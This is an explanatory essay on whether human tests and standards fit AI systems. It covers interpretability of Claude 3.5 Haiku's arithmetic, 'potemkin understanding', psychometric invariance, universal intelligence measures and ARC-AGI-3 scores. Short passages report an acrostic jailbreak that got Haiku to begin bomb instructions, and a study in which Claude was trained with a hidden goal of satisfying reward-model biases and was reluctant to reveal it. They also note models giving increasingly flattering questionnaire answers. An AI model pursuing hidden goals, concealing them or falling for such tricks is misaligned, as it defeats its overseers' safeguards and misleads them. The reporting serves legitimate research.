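Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes an attempt to do this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's language models. Its researchers looked for features, patterns of internal activity that correspond to something recognisable, such as a number that ends in 6. They then traced how some features activated others on the way to an answer. When Haiku added 36 and 59, two processes ran side by side:

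1. One estimated the size of the answer. A number near 36 plus a number near 60 gave a sum of roughly 92.
2. The other found only the last digit. A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.
3. Haiku combined the two results. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

The researchers then asked Haiku how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. People learn this method at school, but the researchers found the same two processes in Haiku as before.

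In the full study on the Transformer Circuits Thread, the researchers also tested whether these features affected the answers. They used a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded, gives 1995, which Haiku correctly predicted as the year of publication. When the researchers replaced the feature for adding 6 and 9 with one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

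Haiku's method resembles human arithmetic in some ways. Many people know the sums of single digits by heart, and someone adding in their head might estimate first, or work out 36 + 60 and take away 1. People often can't explain their own abilities either, such as how they recognise a face. But a child usually learns to carry the 1 and to explain it in the same lesson. Anthropic suggests that Haiku learned to add and to explain addition separately, picking up the explanation from text people had written and developing its own method because training rewarded correct answers. So we can't use a model's human-sounding explanation as evidence that it works in a human way.

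Other findings from the study point towards a likeness to humans. Haiku settled on the word "rabbit" to complete a rhyming couplet before it began the second line, much as people writing verse often choose the rhyme first. When the researchers suppressed the idea of "rabbit", Haiku wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. Asked for the opposite of "small" in several languages, Haiku used the same central features each time, so it seemed to have one concept of smallness rather than one for each language.

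Anthropic says that the method captures only a fraction of what the model computes, even for short questions, and that some of what it reveals may be an artifact of the tools. The study also covers only one model, which newer ones have since overtaken. It is enough to show that a machine can learn to give the right answer and a human explanation of it without using the method it describes, but not how often this happens in today's models.

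### An unfamiliar kind of mistake

The same study examined a trick that got Haiku to begin answering a dangerous question. The first letters of four words in the question spelled "bomb", and Haiku had to put the letters together and explain how to make one. Haiku wrote the word and started to give instructions, but refused to continue after one sentence.

The researchers found that Haiku had produced the letters through separate processes, without first putting the word together internally. A person might do the same when reading out initials one at a time. But a person would normally see the danger once the whole word was on the page, and Haiku didn't. The researchers think it had recognised the word but hadn't yet connected it with the request for instructions. They found that pressure to finish a grammatical sentence also delayed its refusal until the start of the next one.

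Current models may not fall for this trick, but the example is still useful. Researchers examined Haiku's internal workings and found a more mechanical explanation for its behaviour than the human one we might otherwise have given, that Haiku was willing to help and then had second thoughts.

### Which likenesses can we rely on?

We can expect models to share many abilities with people, because developers train them to do things that people do in writing. The overlap may be uneven. Few people would work out the year of each paper in a reference list by adding the volume number to the journal's founding date, but training a model to predict the next word rewards it for doing so. A model may therefore have skills that nobody thought to teach it, and we can't infer from one of these that it has the other skills a person with the same talent would have.

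The evidence for shared concepts is strongest for broad categories of everyday things. We can reasonably presume that a language model groups dogs with other animals, as we do, but not that it draws every finer distinction where we would. None of this is good evidence about the concepts of aliens, because people supplied the words, the photographs and usually the categories. A system that learned about the world through senses unlike ours, without human labels, would be a much better test.

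The uniformity assumption is weakest when applied to inner workings. Language models may process a sentence in an order that resembles the brain's, and at least one plans its rhymes ahead, but the addition study shows that a familiar result can come from a method we don't recognise. We also learn the most about minds in general from this finding, because Haiku used a different method despite all the human text in its training.

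We know least about goals. Schwitzgebel and Pober's mimicry argument applies here too, so we can't infer what a language model wants from how convincingly it writes about ambition or love. Anthropic also describes an experiment in which researchers trained a version of Claude to pursue a hidden goal that no animal evolved to have, satisfying the biases of the programs that developers use to score a model's answers. The model was reluctant to reveal this goal when asked, though the researchers found signs of it in the model's internal features. The experiment shows that a model can have such a goal and still talk like a person, but not that ordinary training produces one. Different goals can also lead to similar means, as Omohundro and Bostrom argued, so even human-like behaviour may be a poor guide to a system's goals.

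## What goes wrong when machines are tested as if they were people?

A teacher marking an arithmetic exam would accept Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer of 95 for 36 + 59 without learning that it had used a method no school teaches. Not seeing the method rarely matters with a pupil, because teachers know how pupils go right and wrong and can generalise from the tiny fraction of possible questions that an exam contains. A pupil who can add six pairs of two-digit numbers can nearly always add a seventh. A score is therefore evidence of understanding only if whoever took the exam succeeds and fails in roughly the ways people do. Developers who report a language model's score on a law exam assume that the model does, usually without saying so.

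Testing machines as if they were people relies on the uniformity assumption. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (Ibrahim and Cheng, 2025) lists five anthropomorphic assumptions in work on language models, including that researchers should evaluate models on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) originally meant for humans. This can lead people to take a pass as proof that the model has the ability a person would normally use to pass, or a failure as proof that it lacks that ability.

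### Keystone questions

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, state the premise formally. They treat a concept, such as the haiku, as a set of rules. An interpretation is a function that labels every relevant piece of text, such as a possible definition or example, as valid or invalid. One interpretation, f*, is correct. People might hold only a small set of interpretations, because they misunderstand things in structured ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way.

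A keystone set is a minimal set of questions that a person can get entirely right only by having the correct interpretation. The argument then runs as follows:

1. A person answers every keystone question correctly.
2. By definition, no mistaken human interpretation gives all those answers.
3. The person's interpretation is therefore f*, and we can trust it on questions we haven't asked.
4. A machine's interpretation may be one that no person would have. It could agree with f* on every keystone question and still be wrong elsewhere.

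Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages supposedly built to impress visitors.

Suppose a test has ten yes-or-no questions, which can be answered in 1,024 ways, but people only ever give four of these sets of answers, the correct one and three mistaken ones. If two of the questions are enough to expose all three mistaken sets, a teacher needs to ask a person only those two. But if a machine could give any of the 1,024 sets, answering those two questions correctly would still leave 256 possible sets, and 255 of them contain a mistake elsewhere.

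According to Mancoridis and colleagues, keystones are a valid test for machines if machines and people have the same possible interpretations of a concept. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, because the test would also work if machines made different mistakes from ours, provided that each mistake showed up on at least one keystone question. To dismiss an exam, then, we have to find a machine that passes it and still gets the concept wrong. Showing that machines make strange errors isn't enough.

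### How often did models fail after passing?

Mancoridis and colleagues looked for such cases by using definitions as keystones. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. They then had to use the concepts in three ways:

- **Classifying:** deciding whether something is an example, such as whether two words form a slant rhyme (a near rhyme).
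- **Generating:** producing an example that meets certain conditions, such as a game in which only one player has a strategy that is always best.
- **Editing:** changing an example so that it does or doesn't fit the concept, such as by filling in the missing part of a haiku.

GPT-4o, for example, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, but when completing a poem in that scheme, it supplied a word that didn't rhyme. It then correctly identified the word as not rhyming.

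Models that had defined a concept correctly still failed about 40% of both the generating and the editing tasks. For generating, the failure rate ranged from 23% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 62% for Qwen2-VL. The models got a little over a quarter of the classifying questions wrong. The reported rate for classifying was 0.55 because guessing would get half of these questions right, so the researchers doubled the error rate to make 1 mean no better than chance.

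The researchers also checked whether models agreed with themselves. Each model produced an example or a non-example of a concept, then had to say which it was in a separate conversation. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, and the reasoning model o3-mini did so less than 2% of the time.

In a further test, each model wrote and answered new questions related to ones it had got right on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark, and then graded its own answers. The researchers included some deliberately wrong answers, so that a model couldn't do well by approving everything. About 31% of the grades were wrong. For example, Claude correctly wrote that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, but disagreed with this answer when grading it.

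### Are these failure rates fair?

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that people also memorise definitions they can't apply. Mancoridis and colleagues partly anticipated this objection by adding classification questions to the keystones, which improved the models' later answers only modestly. But they counted a concept as understood only if the model answered ten more questions correctly, and a model that is right 95% of the time would get all ten right only about 60% of the time.

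Another criticism in the post is that there is no human baseline. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that they think no person who understood the concept would make, but they don't report how often people fail the same tasks. This matters most for the psychological biases. Models had to decide, for instance, whether the author of a Reddit post about a secretive girlfriend showed "naive cynicism", and the correct answer was whatever most of three psychologists had chosen. Well-informed people could easily disagree with that answer.

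The post's complaint about doubling is only partly right. It halves all the main results, which gives a failure rate of 20% for generating and editing. But the researchers had doubled only the classification figures in that table, so the correct rate for those two tasks is about 40%.

A deeper problem is that the formal definition counts any wrong answer as a sign that the model misunderstands the concept, whereas a person can know what a haiku is and still miscount the syllables. The results are good evidence that defining a concept correctly was a poor test of whether these models understood it, but weaker evidence that the models had a consistent, alien idea of each concept. GPT-4o's answers often contradicted each other, which suggests that in many cases it had no consistent idea of the concept.

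The models all date from early 2025 or before, and there seems to be no published repeat of the tests on later ones, so these rates shouldn't be quoted as facts about current systems. Reasoning models already contradicted themselves much less about their own examples, though they were no better than other models at grading answers to related questions. The formal argument doesn't depend on any particular rate, so anyone who uses a human exam to judge a new model still has to check that models that pass can do the other things we expect of people who pass.

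### When does a score mean the same thing?

In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) compare giving human tests to machines with attaching a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but nobody would take a zero to mean that the robot was dead. They worry that publicity about models passing the bar exam encourages misplaced trust, and mention three lawyers whom a US judge sanctioned for citing fake cases that an AI had generated. The lawyers' mistake shows what can happen when people assume that an AI that writes fluently about law also checks its sources as a lawyer would, though it doesn't show that exam results had misled them.

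Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. To compare two groups, we also need measurement invariance, which requires the test to relate to the ability in the same way in both. If X is a person's score, ξ (the Greek letter xi) is their true level of the ability and g is their group, the condition is

F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

where F is the distribution of scores. In words, once we know someone's level of ability, knowing their group shouldn't change the scores we expect. A mathematics test in English breaks this condition if some of the pupils are still learning English, because they will score lower than classmates who are equally good at mathematics.

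For a single question, Sühr and colleagues use a simple model:

X = α + λξ + ε

Here α is the baseline answer, λ is how strongly the answer depends on the trait, and ε is random noise. Suppose people rate the statement "I am talkative" from 1 to 5, with α = 1 and λ = 0.7. A person whose extraversion is 4 will answer about 3.8, and a person whose extraversion is 1 will answer about 1.7. Now suppose that for a machine α is 3.8 and λ is zero. It will also answer about 3.8, but its answer has nothing to do with extraversion. (These numbers are invented.)

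One score isn't enough to tell the two cases apart. Researchers instead collect answers from many respondents and check whether answers to related questions vary together as they do in people, a method called confirmatory factor analysis. With machines, they must first decide what counts as a respondent. A model might be like one person, or like a whole population because it can answer as many different characters. Public leaderboards list thousands of models, but many are variations on a few originals.

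### Giving personality tests to machines

Average scores are particularly poor evidence that a model has a human-like personality. Questionnaires often include pairs of opposite statements, such as "I am talkative" and "I tend to be quiet", and scorers reverse the second. A machine that agrees with everything, answering 4 out of 5 each time, gets 4 for the first statement and 2 for the second, an average of 3. Sühr and colleagues note that in one large human sample the average scores for the five main personality traits ranged from 2.89 to 3.66, so the machine would look much like an average person.

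*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reviews an earlier study in which three models tended to agree with opposite statements, by up to 1.5 points on the scale. Their answers also didn't group into the five traits as people's do, even when they did well on standard checks of internal consistency. In other work it reviews, models gave increasingly flattering answers as a questionnaire went on, especially the more capable models. The paper itself found a gap between how models described themselves and how they behaved, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the questionnaires to predict behaviour.

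*A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) also found that rewording the questions changed the scores of four language models considerably, while people's scores barely changed. The problem extends beyond personality tests. Sühr and colleagues cite a 2026 study which found that human tests of sexism, racism and moral views did not transfer to models, because the scores didn't match how the models behaved on practical tasks.

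*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) disagrees with this use of measurement invariance. It points out that tests often fail the condition even between human cultures, so it is unreasonable to demand it of machines. This is a good objection to concluding from a failed check that models have no stable tendencies, but it doesn't make the scores comparable. If a questionnaire relates to extraversion differently in two countries, we shouldn't use it to rank them, and we shouldn't use it to rank people against machines for the same reason.

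Benchmarks can still be useful even if they don't measure a human trait well. Sühr and colleagues accept that benchmarks often rank models reliably, even when the scores change from one version of a test to another. But this reliability depends on the models having the same training data, so it gives us little reason to trust a ranking that includes people.

### Knowing something and showing it

The opposite error is to read too much into a failure. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) draws on Chomsky's distinction in linguistics between competence (what a system is able to do) and performance (what it does under particular conditions). Babies drop their favourite toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they may just have poor control of their hands. When psychologists put on puppet shows for them, babies stare longer at an object that floats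 without support, which suggests they didn't expect it to float.

The distinction can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees who grow up around people don't learn to speak, but this might be because they have the wrong vocal tract. So researchers raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky with human parents and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, which made it more reasonable to conclude that he lacked the ability.

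Firestone applies the same approach to programs that recognise images, and describes three ways to make comparisons fairer.

A test can compare machines and people more fairly by giving the machine human limits. Researchers can make a program misidentify a picture by altering it in ways too small for people to see. In one study, the programs viewed pictures through a simulated human eye. Researchers then had to add visibly dog-like features to make the programs mistake a cat for a dog, and people who saw the altered picture briefly made the same mistake.

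People should be tested under the same limits as the machines they are compared with. Some programs label a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle", which is less absurd than it seems because they must choose from a fixed list of labels. When people had to choose from the same labels, they agreed with the programs more often than expected by chance.

A comparison of people and machines should use tasks suited to each. People can recognise an object from a small piece of a photograph until the piece shrinks to a critical size, when they suddenly fail. Programs seemed to get worse only gradually when researchers tested them on pieces chosen to suit people. When the researchers chose pieces to suit the programs, the programs failed suddenly as well.

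### What can get in a language model's way?

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, argue that researchers readily suspect that a model succeeded without the relevant competence, but seldom that it failed despite having it. Millière and Rathkopf call this second mistake "auxiliary oversight", because researchers overlook factors outside the ability being tested that can impair a model's performance.

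A test can hide what a model has learned by adding an extra task. To find out whether a model has learned English grammar, researchers can show it "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and ask which is better. But the model must then understand the question and make a judgement about grammar, as well as know the grammar. It often does better if researchers instead measure the probability it assigns to each sentence. Unequal preparation can have a similar effect. In one comparison, people outperformed models on sentences with several nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions and practice. When another researcher included a few examples in the models' prompts, the models did as well as people or better.

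A model may also fail a test because it has too little computation to finish. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing before it answers. It had to say what was too big when someone making lamps from glow sticks needed larger jars. The same model favoured "jars" after a few repetitions and "glow sticks", the correct answer, after more.

Finally, one process in a machine may interfere with another. Small networks trained on clock arithmetic can develop a general method while still containing answers memorised earlier in training. These answers continue to cause errors on new sums until further training removes them.

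### Unfamiliar methods and idealised people

Even when a model succeeds at a task, people may deny that it has the ability because its method differs from the human one. Millière and Rathkopf call this "mechanistic chauvinism". They judge competence by whether the method is general. A model that had only memorised a huge table of sums wouldn't be competent at addition, because it would fail on any sum missing from the table. Haiku combines a rough estimate with an exact last digit, which is unfamiliar but still counts as adding if it works reliably on new sums.

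Someone could object that human thought is the only undisputed example of thinking with language, so we have no other standard to use. Millière and Rathkopf agree that we have to start by looking for abilities like ours, but they think we should revise what we look for as we learn more about machines. If we define an ability partly by the brain tissue that produces it, we rule out machines having it before doing any experiment.

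The human side of the comparison also needs checking. In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, Buckner (2021) calls judging other minds by an exaggerated picture of our own "anthropofabulation". In some older studies, researchers tested children on a familiar adult's lap and chimpanzees behind plexiglass with strangers, then attributed the children's better results to a difference in mental ability.

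Buckner finds the same mistake in the complaint that neural networks need far more examples than people. At 10 to 12 images a second, a baby who plays with a new toy for ten minutes receives 6,000 to 7,200 views of it, and the baby's brain can replay the experience during sleep. Buckner suggests that it would be fairer to count this as tens of thousands of examples than as one. This figure is rough, because successive views are nearly identical and may teach the baby little that is new, but one example is clearly too few.

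Buckner also warns against saying that machines lack "real" or "genuine" abilities. Some critics held that a system has really learned something only if it can use formal definitions to justify what it learned, which would mean that children don't really learn to walk. Critics can also redefine "real" whenever a machine passes the previous test.

These arguments remove some bad reasons for denying abilities to machines, but they don't establish that machines have them. People and machines may make the same mistake for different reasons. Buckner's point does strengthen the case for a human baseline in the potemkin study, since the researchers assumed without testing that people who can define a concept can also use it.

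### Could "it works differently" excuse any failure?

If nobody had to say how the machine differed from a person, a defender could excuse every wrong answer by claiming that the machine understood in its own way or that some obstacle had interfered. Such an explanation is worth considering only if it identifies the alternative method or the obstacle and predicts what will happen when researchers change the test.

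Millière and Rathkopf give the example of a dispute about analogy puzzles. In one such puzzle, ABC becomes ABE, so MNO should become MNQ, because the last letter moves two places along the alphabet. Language models did well on puzzles like this, but got worse when researchers scrambled the alphabet. Critics concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. The researchers who had reported the original success replied that the models were bad at counting positions in an unfamiliar list, which the new puzzles required.

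This reply is right only if models do badly at counting positions even when there is no analogy to work out, and do much better at the scrambled puzzles when they have a tool that counts for them.

Sometimes a machine's failure can't be blamed on an unfair test. Firestone describes nine image-recognition networks that were trained to tell whether two shapes were the same or different, and did little or no better than chance. Blurred vision couldn't explain this, and the networks chose between the same two answers as people. On one version, people needed six examples, while the best network was still not significantly better than chance after a million. Ducklings can also tell same from different, so the task wasn't suited only to humans. It was reasonable to conclude that those networks lacked the ability, though the results aren't evidence about networks with other designs.

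### One exam question, worked through

A school exam includes this question: "A car travels 60 km to a town at 30 km/h and returns along the same road at 60 km/h. What is its average speed?" The outward journey takes two hours and the return takes one, so the car covers 120 km in three hours, an average of 40 km/h. People who don't understand average speed usually answer 45, halfway between the two speeds, so when a person answers 40, it is fairly good evidence that they understand the concept.

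A machine answers 40. There are at least three possible explanations:

- **Recall:** it has seen this question before and remembers the answer.
- **A narrow formula:** whenever it sees two speeds, a and b, it calculates 2ab/(a + b). This gives 40 here, but it is correct only when the two distances are equal.
- **A general method:** it can work out average speed for any journey.

We can tell these apart by changing the question. If the distance is 120 km and the speeds are 40 and 60 km/h, the answer is 48. A machine that only remembers the original will probably get this wrong, but the narrow formula still works. If the car instead travels for one hour at 30 km/h and one hour at 60 km/h, the answer is 45, and the formula wrongly gives 40.

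A third set of questions uses awkward numbers, such as 137 km at 43 km/h and back at 59 km/h. Half have equal distances and half have equal times. The machine answers them first without a calculator and then with one. The table gives invented results for four machines and a group of people. All of them got the original question right. Each score is the number of correct answers out of 100.

| | New numbers | Equal times | Awkward numbers | Awkward numbers with calculator | Best-supported conclusion |
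|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine A | 8 | 5 | 1 | 6 | It remembered the original answer |
| Machine B | 97 | 3 | 22 | 49 | It uses the narrow formula |
| Machine C | 96 | 95 | 35 | 94 | It has a general method but calculates badly |
| Machine D | 58 | 61 | 24 | 59 | It is unreliable, for reasons still unknown |
| People | 88 | 84 | 30 | 86 | Most have a general method but calculate badly |

A tester who used only the original question would have given all four machines the same mark. Judged only on the awkward numbers, Machine C might have seemed not to understand average speed, but the people did slightly worse, so the same conclusion would have to apply to them.

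The calculator helps Machine C without revealing the idea being tested, since Machine A still fails with a calculator and Machine B still gets only about half the questions right. Bad arithmetic is therefore a good explanation for Machine C's mistakes, but not for those of the other two.

Machine D shows why one question of each kind isn't enough. It would get one new-numbers question and one equal-times question both right about 35% of the time, and could easily be mistaken for Machine C. The next step would be to let it write out its working. If its scores rose to around 95%, the problem was probably a lack of room to calculate. If they stayed near 60%, we should conclude that it can't reliably work out average speeds, with or without written working.

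Suppose researchers look inside Machine C and find that it never calculates the total distance. It multiplies each speed by the share of the time spent at that speed and adds the results. For the original question, this gives two-thirds of 30 plus one-third of 60, which is 40. Few pupils learn this method, but it is correct for every journey, so the machine should not lose marks for using it.

But the researchers might find that the machine takes the midpoint of the two speeds and subtracts a correction learned from examples. That method should fail when the speeds are very different from those in the examples. They could test it on a journey out at 5 km/h and back at 500 km/h, where the average speed is about 9.9 km/h. If the machine gave 150 km/h, they would have found a limit of its ability.

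The example suggests making the checks in this order:

1. Decide exactly which ability the test is for, and what someone with that ability should be able to do besides pass it.
2. List the other ways a machine could pass, and write new questions on which they would give different answers.
3. Ask enough questions of each kind to tell a reliable method from luck.
4. If the machine fails, say what might be getting in its way, remove only that, and make sure the change doesn't also help machines that lack the ability.
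5. Give people the same questions under conditions that are as similar as possible.
6. If the machine uses an unfamiliar method, work out where that method should fail and test it there.

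## Should machine intelligence be measured against people at all?

Careful checks make a human exam fairer to a machine, but people still choose the questions, so a machine gets no credit for an ability that nobody thought to test. Some computer scientists have therefore tried to define intelligence without mentioning people. Others think this can't work and prefer to state the human standard openly. A more recent approach is to rate tasks by how demanding they are and measure how demanding a task each system can manage.

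### A score with no people in it

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a measure that would apply to people, dogs, flies and computer programs. They could not use IQ, because it only compares a person with other people. They started by informally defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

An environment here is anything that responds to an agent's actions with observations and a numerical reward, such as a game that pays for each win. The reward works like a treat in animal training, since we can't explain to a dog what we want. An agent's universal intelligence is its expected reward in each environment, multiplied by a weight and added up over all environments:

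Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π (pi) is the agent, and Υ (upsilon) is its score.
- μ (mu) is an environment. The sum (Σ) covers every environment that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never total more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The computer that runs the program is the reference machine.
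- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight, which halves with every extra bit.

Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because they think an intelligent agent tries simple explanations first. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but it gives 58 as the fifth.

Suppose there were only two environments. The switching game pays whenever the agent presses a different button from last time. The coin game, adapted from an example of Legg and Hutter's, pays for correctly guessing how many heads will come up when two fair coins land. The payments in each game shrink so that they total at most 1. One agent, Switcher, changes its answer every time, and in the coin game alternates between "none" and "two", each of which is right a quarter of the time. The other, Sticker, always presses the same button and always guesses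 "one", which is right half the time. On one reference machine the shortest programs for the two games are 3 and 6 bits long, and on another they are 6 and 3 bits long. (These lengths are invented, and real ones would be greater.)

| | Switching game | Coin game | Score on first machine | Score on second machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switcher | 1 | 1/4 | 1/8 + 1/256 ≈ 0.129 | 1/64 + 1/32 ≈ 0.047 |
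| Sticker | 0 | 1/2 | 0 + 1/128 ≈ 0.008 | 0 + 1/16 ≈ 0.063 |

Switcher is more intelligent on the first machine and Sticker on the second, although both behave exactly as before.

There is a fixed limit on how far program lengths can differ between machines, but weights can still change greatly because each bit doubles or halves a weight. A difference of 100 bits could change a weight by a factor of about 10³⁰. Legg and Hutter knew that the order of agents could change, but expected the effect to be minor for very capable agents if the machine was simple.

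Leike and Hutter (2015) later proved, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, that any computable way of behaving can score almost the maximum on some reference machine. For any set of rules for acting, however silly, there is a machine on which one particular environment has a very short program. This environment behaves normally while the agent follows the rules, but gives no further reward once the agent breaks them. An agent that scores highest on another machine can score almost the minimum on this one. Such machines are contrived, but nobody has found an agreed way to say which machine is the natural one, so someone has to choose the machine.

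K is also impossible to compute in general. To be sure that a program is the shortest, we would need to know what all the shorter ones do, and no general method can determine which of them will ever finish. Practical tests therefore use substitutes. José Hernández-Orallo's C-test, which Legg and Hutter describe, accounts for a program's running time as well as its length. One of its easier questions is to find the next letter in a, d, g, j (the answer is m), and a harder one is to continue a, a, z, c, y, e, x (g). Legg and Veness (2011) tried to turn the full measure into a usable test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

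Some of the measure's assumptions would remain even if K were easy to calculate. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the wide range of environments but rejects simplicity as a reason for the weights. Using the formula also means assuming that the agent wants the reward. An alien with its own interests might ignore the rewards and score close to zero, however clever it was. Legg and Hutter call their measure "in no way anthropocentric", and it doesn't depend on other minds having our abilities, but anyone who used it to test such an alien would be making an assumption about its goals.

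### Stating the human standard openly

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) objects to measuring intelligence by skill. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must be good at learning, and could probably learn other things. Developers can give a program the same skill by building in knowledge or training it on a huge number of games. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Roughly, this is how far the tasks it masters go beyond what it already knew, divided by the prior knowledge and experience it needed, and averaged over a chosen range of tasks. Suppose two programs master a game of difficulty 12 and both start with 2 units of prior knowledge. If one needs 4 units of experience and the other needs 58, the first scores 2 and the second 0.2.

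Someone has to choose which tasks a measure of intelligence covers. Chollet cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that all problem-solving methods do equally well on average across all possible problems. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem doesn't affect their measure, because it gives simple environments more weight. Their reply is fair, but it implies that a measure needs some weighting.

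Chollet also argues that human intelligence is much less general than it seems. People are good at finding a short route through a handful of towns, but when they look for the longest route, they do worse than a very simple rule: always go to the farthest town left. They can pack shapes together in two dimensions, find it much harder in three and can't do it in four. Chollet compares this with physical fitness, which lets an athlete run, swim and climb but not survive on Venus. Chollet concludes that we can only measure intelligence over a stated range of tasks, and that the range that matters to people is the only one we can assess at present, so a human frame of reference is "necessary".

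A measure of intelligence seems to need a stated range of tasks. The human range is often the most useful, but it isn't the only possible one. Legg and Hutter mention that rats learn some relationships much more easily by smell than through other senses. Researchers can design tests around smell even though they could never do well on them.

To compare people and machines fairly, Chollet also wants tests to rely only on knowledge that humans seem to be born with, such as the ideas that the world contains objects, that some things pursue goals, and that small collections have a number. A mind that started with different ideas might do badly on these tests even if it learned very fast. From a low score, we could conclude only that it was slow to learn tasks built on our ideas. This restriction does no harm as long as everyone remembers it, as with Jill Tarter's definition of intelligence for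 SETI as the ability to build large transmitters.

### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation builds benchmarks based on Chollet's approach. The newest, ARC-AGI-3, appeared in March 2026 and consists of 135 small games on a 64-by-64 grid. Nobody tells players what the controls do or how to win. According to *Schema* (2026), 25 of the games are public, and the foundation keeps the rest for its own tests and a competition.

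According to the benchmark's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a machine that takes 100 moves to finish a level scores (10/100)², or 1%, if a good human player takes 10. A machine that takes twice as many moves as the human scores 25%. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that only moves in the game count, so a system can think for any length of time without losing marks. The score also leaves out everything a system learned before the game began, which Chollet's definition would include.

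When ARC-AGI-3 launched, people had solved every game, while the best AI model scored 0.37%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The comparison was a little unfair, because the figure for people counted games solved, while the models also lost marks for extra moves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games under the models' rules, which was still far ahead of any model in March.

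ARC Prize analysed 160 runs by two models that spring, and The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes the findings. The models showed what looked like failures of reasoning. They often identified what a single move did but failed to work out the game as a whole, or misidentified it as an old arcade game such as Breakout.

In July, OpenAI found another possible cause. The harness, the software that connects a model to the games, deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. It also dropped the oldest part of the record when it grew too long. OpenAI changed the harness to keep the reasoning and summarise old moves, and its model GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. Millière and Rathkopf had warned that researchers overlook obstacles of this kind. ARC Prize had analysed different models, though, so we can't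 tell how many of those models' mistakes had the same cause.

Scores rose quickly after that. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% in September on the standard setup, where a model carries forward only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9% on an adapted setup that also kept its private reasoning. In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% and 100% on the two setups, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* reports a score of 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the standard setup.

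Programs written for the benchmark have also improved. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning entry for ARC-AGI-3 in this year's competition scored 72.56% and can run without an internet connection. The results came out on 4 December.

### One model, two scores

GPT-6 Astra is the same model in both setups, so the gap between its 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on the adapted one must come from what it can remember during a game. In the standard setup, the model loses its reasoning after each move and keeps only its notes. The human testers kept their memories, so the adapted setup is the better test of whether the model can work out an unfamiliar game. The standard score still reflects a real weakness, because a model that took better notes would have lost less. That matters to anyone who uses the model with software that discards its reasoning.

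The scores at different levels of reasoning effort support this explanation. On the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every level. On the standard setup, it scored 62.7% at the highest level, 17.5% at the low level and 35.2% with reasoning turned off. It may have done better with reasoning off than at the low level because a model with no private reasoning puts more of its thinking into its notes, which the harness keeps.

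Engineers can also put their own knowledge of a game into a harness. The Decoder's launch report says that with one such harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the harness's designers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Chollet says developers can buy this sort of skill. OpenAI's settings differ because they contain nothing about the games and the company uses them in its ordinary products. The Decoder reports that Chollet accepts general-purpose settings of this kind but not ones built for the benchmark.

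The setup may even affect which model comes first. ARC Prize's results table lists GPT-6.2 at 100% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The table doesn't name the setup, but its score for GPT-6 matches the one from the adapted setup, so these two scores probably come from that setup too. If so, Fable leads on the standard setup and GPT-6.2 leads on the adapted one, much as Switcher and Sticker changed places when we changed the reference machine. An ARC-AGI-3 score means little unless we know the setup.

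Training can raise scores as well. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, nearly four times the previous record. But The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a private set of puzzle games on which the model improved much less. Opus 5 did worse than an earlier version when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. The creator of the games thinks this pattern fits training on similar puzzles, though the test can't show what data Anthropic used. Keeping the games secret doesn't prevent such training, because developers can write their own games in the same style.

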